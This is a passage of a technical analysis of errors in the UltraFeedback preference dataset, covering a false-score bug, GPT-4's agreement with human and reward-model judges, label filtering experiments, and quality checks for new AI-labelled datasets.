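A clean test would change the false 10s and nothing else. Researchers could build four sets of pairs from the same prompts, leaving out the TruthfulQA questions:

| Set | How to pick the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Faulty | Highest overall score before the repair |
| Repaired | Highest overall score after the repair |
| Random errors | As in the repaired set, but with as many randomly selected pairs flipped as the bug had flipped |
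| Aspects | Highest mean aspect rating |

Drawing the rejected answers at random again for each set would change far more pairs than the repair does. The researchers can avoid this by putting the four answers to each prompt in a random order once and keeping that order for all the sets. The rejected answer is then the first one in the order that is not the chosen answer. Each of the other three still has an equal chance of selection, but the rejected answer differs between two sets only if the first answer in the order is the chosen one in just one of them.

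In the earlier example with answers A to D, where D has the false 10, suppose the random order is C, A, D, B. Then the faulty set contains D over C, and the repaired set contains A over C. If the order is A, C, D, B, the faulty set contains D over A, and the repaired set still contains A over C, because A can't be both chosen and rejected. For every prompt without a false 10, the two sets contain the same pair.

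Each comparison between the resulting models then has one meaning:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faulty and repaired | The harm done by the bug |
| Random errors and faulty | Whether false 10s do more harm than the same number of random flips |
| Repaired and aspects | Which score works better once the data is fixed, Argilla's open question |

All the models should start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same settings. Each set should have several runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the order of the training data. If the half-point gap between the two PPO averages is typical, single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. About eight runs per set, or 32 in total, would then give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. Tunstall and colleagues needed two to four hours per run on 16 A100 chips, so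 the experiment would take 64 to 128 hours on the same hardware. The estimate of the variation rests on just two results, so it would be sensible to measure it in a few trial runs first.

General benchmarks can measure the effect of the correction only roughly, because few of their questions would lead a model to give an empty or off-topic reply. Ivison and colleagues also found that AlpacaEval results kept improving with longer PPO training while performance on mathematics and precise instructions declined, so a single chat test doesn't show how a model performs on other tasks.

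A more sensitive test would use new pairs, each with a blank or off-task reply and an adequate answer, and measure how often training had shifted each model toward the adequate answer. If this happened in 95% of pairs for the model trained on the corrected data and 80% for the model trained on the faulty data, 200 pairs would separate the two by more than four standard errors. Researchers should also count the blank and off-task replies that each model writes to ordinary prompts, because a model can rank a blank reply too highly without ever writing one.

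## What correcting the scores leaves unsettled in AI-labelled data

Correcting the false 10s doesn't show whether GPT-4 judged the answers well. General-purpose reward models' rankings differ from about a quarter of UltraFeedback's labels, far more than the bug could have flipped. GPT-4 is wrong in some of these pairs, the reward models are wrong in some, and in others neither answer is clearly better.

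### How often people agreed with GPT-4

The human check by Cui and colleagues, in which three students compared 400 pairs, is the most direct evidence about GPT-4's judgment. The table shows how often any two judges gave the same verdict (a win, a tie or a loss):

| Judge | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
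| Annotator 1 | – | 58.1% | 54.7% | 60.3% |
| Annotator 2 | 58.1% | – | 55.4% | 63.3% |
| Annotator 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% | – | 62.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% between two annotators. With 400 pairs, sampling error could explain the difference, so GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched one another.

Cui and colleagues conclude from the last column that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better than their individual ones. But the column doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person, because it compares GPT-4's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people, and each person's verdicts with the majority verdict of two people and GPT-4.

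A simple model explains why GPT-4 agreed more with the majority than with individuals. Suppose that every pair has one right verdict, that each annotator gives it with probability $a$, and that mistakes are independent and split evenly between the two wrong verdicts. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 56.1% gives $a = 0.72$, and GPT-4's 59.7% then implies that it gives the right verdict 78% of the time. With these values, GPT-4 should match the majority on 65% of all pairs, or on 71% if pairs without a majority are excluded. The reported 68.6% lies between the two, so the rise from 59.7% is about the size expected when a vote cancels some of the annotators' individual mistakes.

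If the model is right, GPT-4 gives a wrong verdict on 22% of pairs, though some of those would be ties that it called as wins or losses. The estimate could easily be too low, because the model assumes that the students and GPT-4 make mistakes independently. If both favour long or confident answers, they will sometimes make the same mistake, and the model will count it as a correct verdict. Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can be biased by an answer's position, length and style.

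### Why 33% is too low a baseline

The 33% baseline holds only if at least one judge gives all three verdicts equally often. That was not the case for most of the 400 pairs, because 300 of them came from three test sets on which Cui and colleagues compared their own model with an older OpenAI model, and theirs usually won.

They also had a second AI judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, evaluate these test answers with the same prompts as GPT-4. After leaving out pairs on which all three people had given different verdicts, they had 266 pairs. Their model won this often:

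| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

If two judges ignored the answers and assigned wins at random, one at GPT-4's rate and the other at the human majority's, both would say "win" on 66% of the AlpacaEval pairs. The same calculation, with ties and losses included, gives 45% for Evol-Instruct and 39% for UltraChat. Chance agreement therefore averages about 50% across the three tests, which makes the 68.6% agreement much less impressive.

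The baseline is probably closer to 33% for UltraFeedback's own pairs, since randomly drawn models wrote the answers and neither side had a built-in advantage. But the reported agreement rates combine all four sources. Even a separate rate for UltraFeedback would have a margin of error of about 10 points, because it would be based on 100 pairs.

The averages in the last row are also misleading because large differences cancel out. GPT-4's average is only 3 points above the human one, but it gave the model a win rate 11 points lower than people did on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 points higher on UltraChat. Claude 3 Sonnet differed from people in the same direction as GPT-4 on all three tests, and by more on two of them. Three tests are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that two AI judges can agree where people would disagree with both.

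GPT-4 was weaker on reasoning tasks, which included coding, math and logic. It gave fewer ties and more losses than people did. Cui and colleagues then had an expert work out the correct answers, and counted a tie when both models were right or both were wrong. This gave 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the human verdicts. These percentages fit 8, 5 and 6 cases out of 19, or a multiple of that, so the sample may have been very small. Still, the result suggests that a correctly recorded GPT-4 label deserves less trust on a math problem than on a writing task.

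### Checking the labels with reward models

People can check only a few hundred pairs, but a reward model can score a whole dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* used FsfairX, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, to score both answers in each pair of five public preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answer scored higher in about 75% of pairs.

The rate was also between 70% and 80% for three of the other datasets, including HelpSteer, whose scores came from human annotators. Disagreement over about a quarter of the labels is therefore not unique to AI labelling.

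The reward model's 75% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's lower agreement with people, because a reward model almost never gives a tie and so has a chance level of 50%. The reward model covered half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If GPT-4's chance level is 33%, it covered 40% of that distance with single annotators and 53% with their majority. A higher chance level would lower both figures.

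*When Data is the Algorithm* calls FsfairX independent, but its developers had trained it partly on UltraFeedback, which could have raised its agreement with the labels. In *Helpful or Safe?*, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which had no training on UltraFeedback, agreed with 73.0% of the labels. With 500 pairs, the standard error is 2 points, so this is not measurably different from FsfairX's 75%. FsfairX's training on UltraFeedback therefore probably made little difference to its agreement.

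If Skywork and the study's other general-purpose scorer, ArmoRM-8B (74.6%), disagreed with the labels independently, both would score the rejected answer higher in only about 7% of pairs (27.0% × 25.4%). A much larger overlap would mean either that those labels are wrong or that the two scorers share a bias.

### What the safety scorer measured

*Helpful or Safe?* argues that UltraFeedback's labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. As evidence, it reports that its safety scorer, a part of ArmoRM trained on separate safety data, matched the labels on 45.2% of pairs, which is 24 pairs fewer than half.

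Helpfulness and safety conflict only when one answer in a pair is more helpful and the other is safer. Few UltraFeedback prompts are likely to produce such pairs. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and an automatic classifier used in *When Data is the Algorithm* rated 95% to 98% of the samples in each of the paper's datasets as safe.

If 25 of the 500 pairs (5%) involved a real safety question, GPT-4's labels disagreed with the safety scorer on all 25, and the other 475 pairs split evenly, overall agreement would be 47.5%. Even this extreme case would account for only about half of the shortfall. The rest would have to come from sampling error or from the scorer's biases on harmless prompts, such as a bias toward cautious or short answers.

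Testing whether the labels actively favour unsafe answers would require a sample of prompts on which the two answers clearly differ in safety.

### The reward model as another fallible judge

A reward model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't reveal which judge is wrong. If GPT-4's label is right with probability $a$, the reward model is right with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

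$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

An agreement rate of 75% fits many combinations of $a$ and $r$:

| Reward model is right | GPT-4's label is right | Share of disputed pairs with a wrong label | Share of agreed pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 92% | 27% | 2.2% |
| 85% | 86% | 49% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 68% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Counting disagreements between the labels and the reward model, as the audits do, doesn't show which is wrong in each case. Anywhere from none to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

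The table also shows why a fallible reward model can still be useful as a filter. In the third row, about half of the disputed pairs have correct labels, so dropping all of them loses a lot of good data, but it also cuts the share of wrong labels in the training set from 14% to 2.9%. Whether that is worth losing a quarter of the pairs depends on how well models train on the rest.

The independence assumption matters here too. If both judges favour longer answers, they agree on some wrong labels, and the filter keeps those labels. The figures in the last column are then too favourable.

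### Training without the disputed pairs

Retraining gives evidence that doesn't depend on either judge. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, the researchers trained two models with DPO, once on all UltraFeedback pairs and once on only those where FsfairX preferred the chosen answer. They then averaged the results on 14 tests, including mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions:

| Starting model | Before DPO | All pairs | Agreed pairs only |
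|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 51.39 | 52.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 58.39 | 59.04 |

Dropping the disputed pairs increased DPO's gain from 1.30 to 2.76 points for Llama and from 1.84 to 2.49 for Qwen. Neither GPT-4 nor FsfairX grades the tests used to measure these gains. The improvement suggests that FsfairX was right about at least some of the disputed pairs, because removing only correctly labelled pairs would be unlikely to help.

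The same filter raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets with both models. These ten results are not fully independent, since one of the other datasets, TuluDPO, contains UltraFeedback data. But they make it unlikely that the improvement on UltraFeedback was due to chance.

More than half of Llama's improvement came from two tests, a programming test called HumanEval (up 6.7 points) and TruthfulQA (up 4.5). Without them, the average improvement is 0.8 points. The TruthfulQA gain is doubtful because, as *MAPES* reports, 747 of the test's 817 questions appear word for word in UltraFeedback's binarized pairs.

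That overlap doesn't always inflate the score. The training and validation pairs in *MAPES* contained 576 of the questions, and the paper reports one model's score on the other 241 separately. The model answered 44.8% of these correctly in one version of the test, compared with 43.3% of the full set. Other training methods could give a different result, so this check is worth repeating for each model.

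Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the dropped labels were wrong. Many disputed pairs may simply contain two answers of similar quality, and removing them could help whichever answer was marked as chosen. A further experiment in *When Data is the Algorithm* bears on this. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, and compared two filters:

| Pairs kept | Change for Llama | Change for Qwen |
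|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has the higher reward | +0.72 | +0.37 |
| Reward gap is among the largest 40% | −1.08 | −0.67 |

Keeping only pairs with large score gaps made both models worse, which suggests that close pairs were not the whole problem. However, that filter also discarded about 60% of the data, probably far more than the other one did, so the loss of data may have outweighed any benefit from clearer pairs.

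Two more training runs would strengthen the evidence. One would drop the same number of pairs at random, to measure the effect of a smaller dataset. The other would keep the disputed pairs but swap their chosen and rejected answers, which should help more than dropping them if most of their labels are wrong, and do harm if most are right.

Filtering by reward alone was also not enough to build a good dataset. When the researchers merged all five datasets and applied only this filter, Llama averaged 51.74, below the 53.96 it reached on unfiltered TuluDPO. There is no result for the merged data without the filter, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter lowered the score. When the researchers also selected for well-written prompts and a balanced mix of tasks, Llama reached 56.04. The same selection without the reward filter gave 52.86, so correct labels seem to matter most when the prompts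 are already well chosen.

### Choosing different pairs

Developers can also collect new answers and labels for the same prompts. When Melikidze and colleagues did this using Zephyr's rule for picking pairs, the newer answers and judge did not measurably improve DPO training.

Two methods designed to pick answers that differ widely in quality worked better. Both use a group of small networks to predict each answer's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. DRTS draws plausible scores at random from these predictions and picks one answer with a high draw and one with a low draw. DeltaUCB picks the two answers whose scores could plausibly be furthest apart, given the uncertainty. The judge then rates only two answers per prompt instead of four.

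A third method, DeltaQwen, uses no judge at all. It always takes an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as the chosen one and an answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion as the rejected one. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the four | Reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
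| Original UltraFeedback | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.295 |
| Zephyr's rule repeated | 0.037 | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| DRTS | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the average, and below 0.02 on the reward-model test, as noise. By that standard, both of their methods clearly beat the original pairs for DPO. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the new pairs did better than models trained on the whole original dataset.

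However, DeltaUCB did no better than the original pairs on GSM8K or on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. Its lead comes from TruthfulQA and above all from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the answers. The copy of UltraFeedback used here leaves out the TruthfulQA questions, so the TruthfulQA results are more reliable than usual. The AlpacaEval gains could partly reflect a style that AI judges rate highly.

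DeltaQwen had the highest average for DPO even though it used no quality labels. When one answer comes from a much stronger model, that answer is usually better. But the pairs were poor training data for a reward model, which has to rank answers from many sources, not just distinguish a large Qwen model's answers from a small one's.

A large gap between two answers also makes any judge's mistakes less likely to reverse their order. Keeping only large gaps did harm in the HelpSteer3 experiment, but that filter threw away every prompt whose existing pair was close. Melikidze and colleagues instead kept the prompts and looked for a better pair among 30 answers.

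### Filtering with GPT-4's own ratings

A developer without a reward model or new answers can use the aspect ratings that come with UltraFeedback. *MAPES* gives exact counts for one such filter:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Binarized dataset | About 55,000 |
| Complete ratings, chosen answer preferred overall, no extremely long texts | 43,080 |
| Chosen answer rated higher on at least one quality | 37,663 |
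| After setting aside 2,000 pairs for validation | 35,663 |
| Equal numbers for each of the four qualities | 21,828 |

The figure of about 36,000 pairs given elsewhere in the paper comes from the fourth row. The third step is the most informative. It removed 5,417 pairs (12.6% of those left after the second step) in which the chosen answer had the better overall result but GPT-4 had not rated it higher on any of the four qualities.

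Such a filter would remove many of the pairs that the scoring bug flipped. In the earlier example with answers A to D, it would very likely remove the flipped pair D over A. A pair whose chosen answer is blank could still pass if GPT-4 rated the blank answer higher for truthfulness.

The researchers then assigned each pair to the quality with the largest gap, to train a separate part of the model on each quality, so the blank reply could become an example of truthfulness. Also requiring the chosen answer to have a higher mean aspect rating would remove the blank reply whenever the rejected answer was better on average.

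*MAPES* doesn't show how much the filter helps, because every method in its main comparison used the same filtered pairs.

### Checks for a new dataset

These studies and the history of the bug support four checks for anyone building a new AI-labelled dataset. The checks catch different errors, and the first three require few resources.

A program that collects scores from an AI judge should store each reply in full, next to the score it extracted, so that anyone can extract the scores again and compare. For UltraFeedback, this would have meant keeping about 37 million tokens of critiques with their final score lines, which is well under a gigabyte of text. The comparison finds recording errors, including false 1s and wrong scores in the middle of the scale, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

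The fastest way to notice a fault like the false 10s is to sort the records by score and read the top and bottom ones. By Argilla's count, someone who reads 20 top-scored answers with scores of 9 or more has a 98% chance of seeing at least one suspect record, compared with 47% for 20 top-scored answers from random prompts. It also helps to calculate the average aspect rating for each overall score. The average should rise with the score, so a sudden drop at 10 would reveal the problem before anyone reads any answers.

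A dataset's developer should collect two independent scores for each answer, at least from separate requests, so that one recording error can't affect both. Using judges from different companies gives more protection against one model's habits, though two such judges can still differ from people in the same way, as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 did. The developer should publish both scores along with the final pairs, so that others can choose a stricter or looser filter.

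Several people should judge each pair in a sample drawn from the dataset itself, with ties allowed. About 400 pairs give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is enough to measure general agreement but not to find a fault that affects 3% of prompts. For reasoning tasks, someone should work out the correct answer first, because a fluent wrong solution can mislead both people and AI judges.

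A second human sample should consist only of pairs on which the two automatic scores disagree. With 200 such pairs, the developer can estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, what share of the disputed labels people consider wrong. If the share is close to 100%, reversing the labels is better than dropping the pairs. If it is near 50%, the labels carry almost no information, so dropping the pairs loses little. If it is low, the second scorer is usually wrong on these pairs, and they should stay in.
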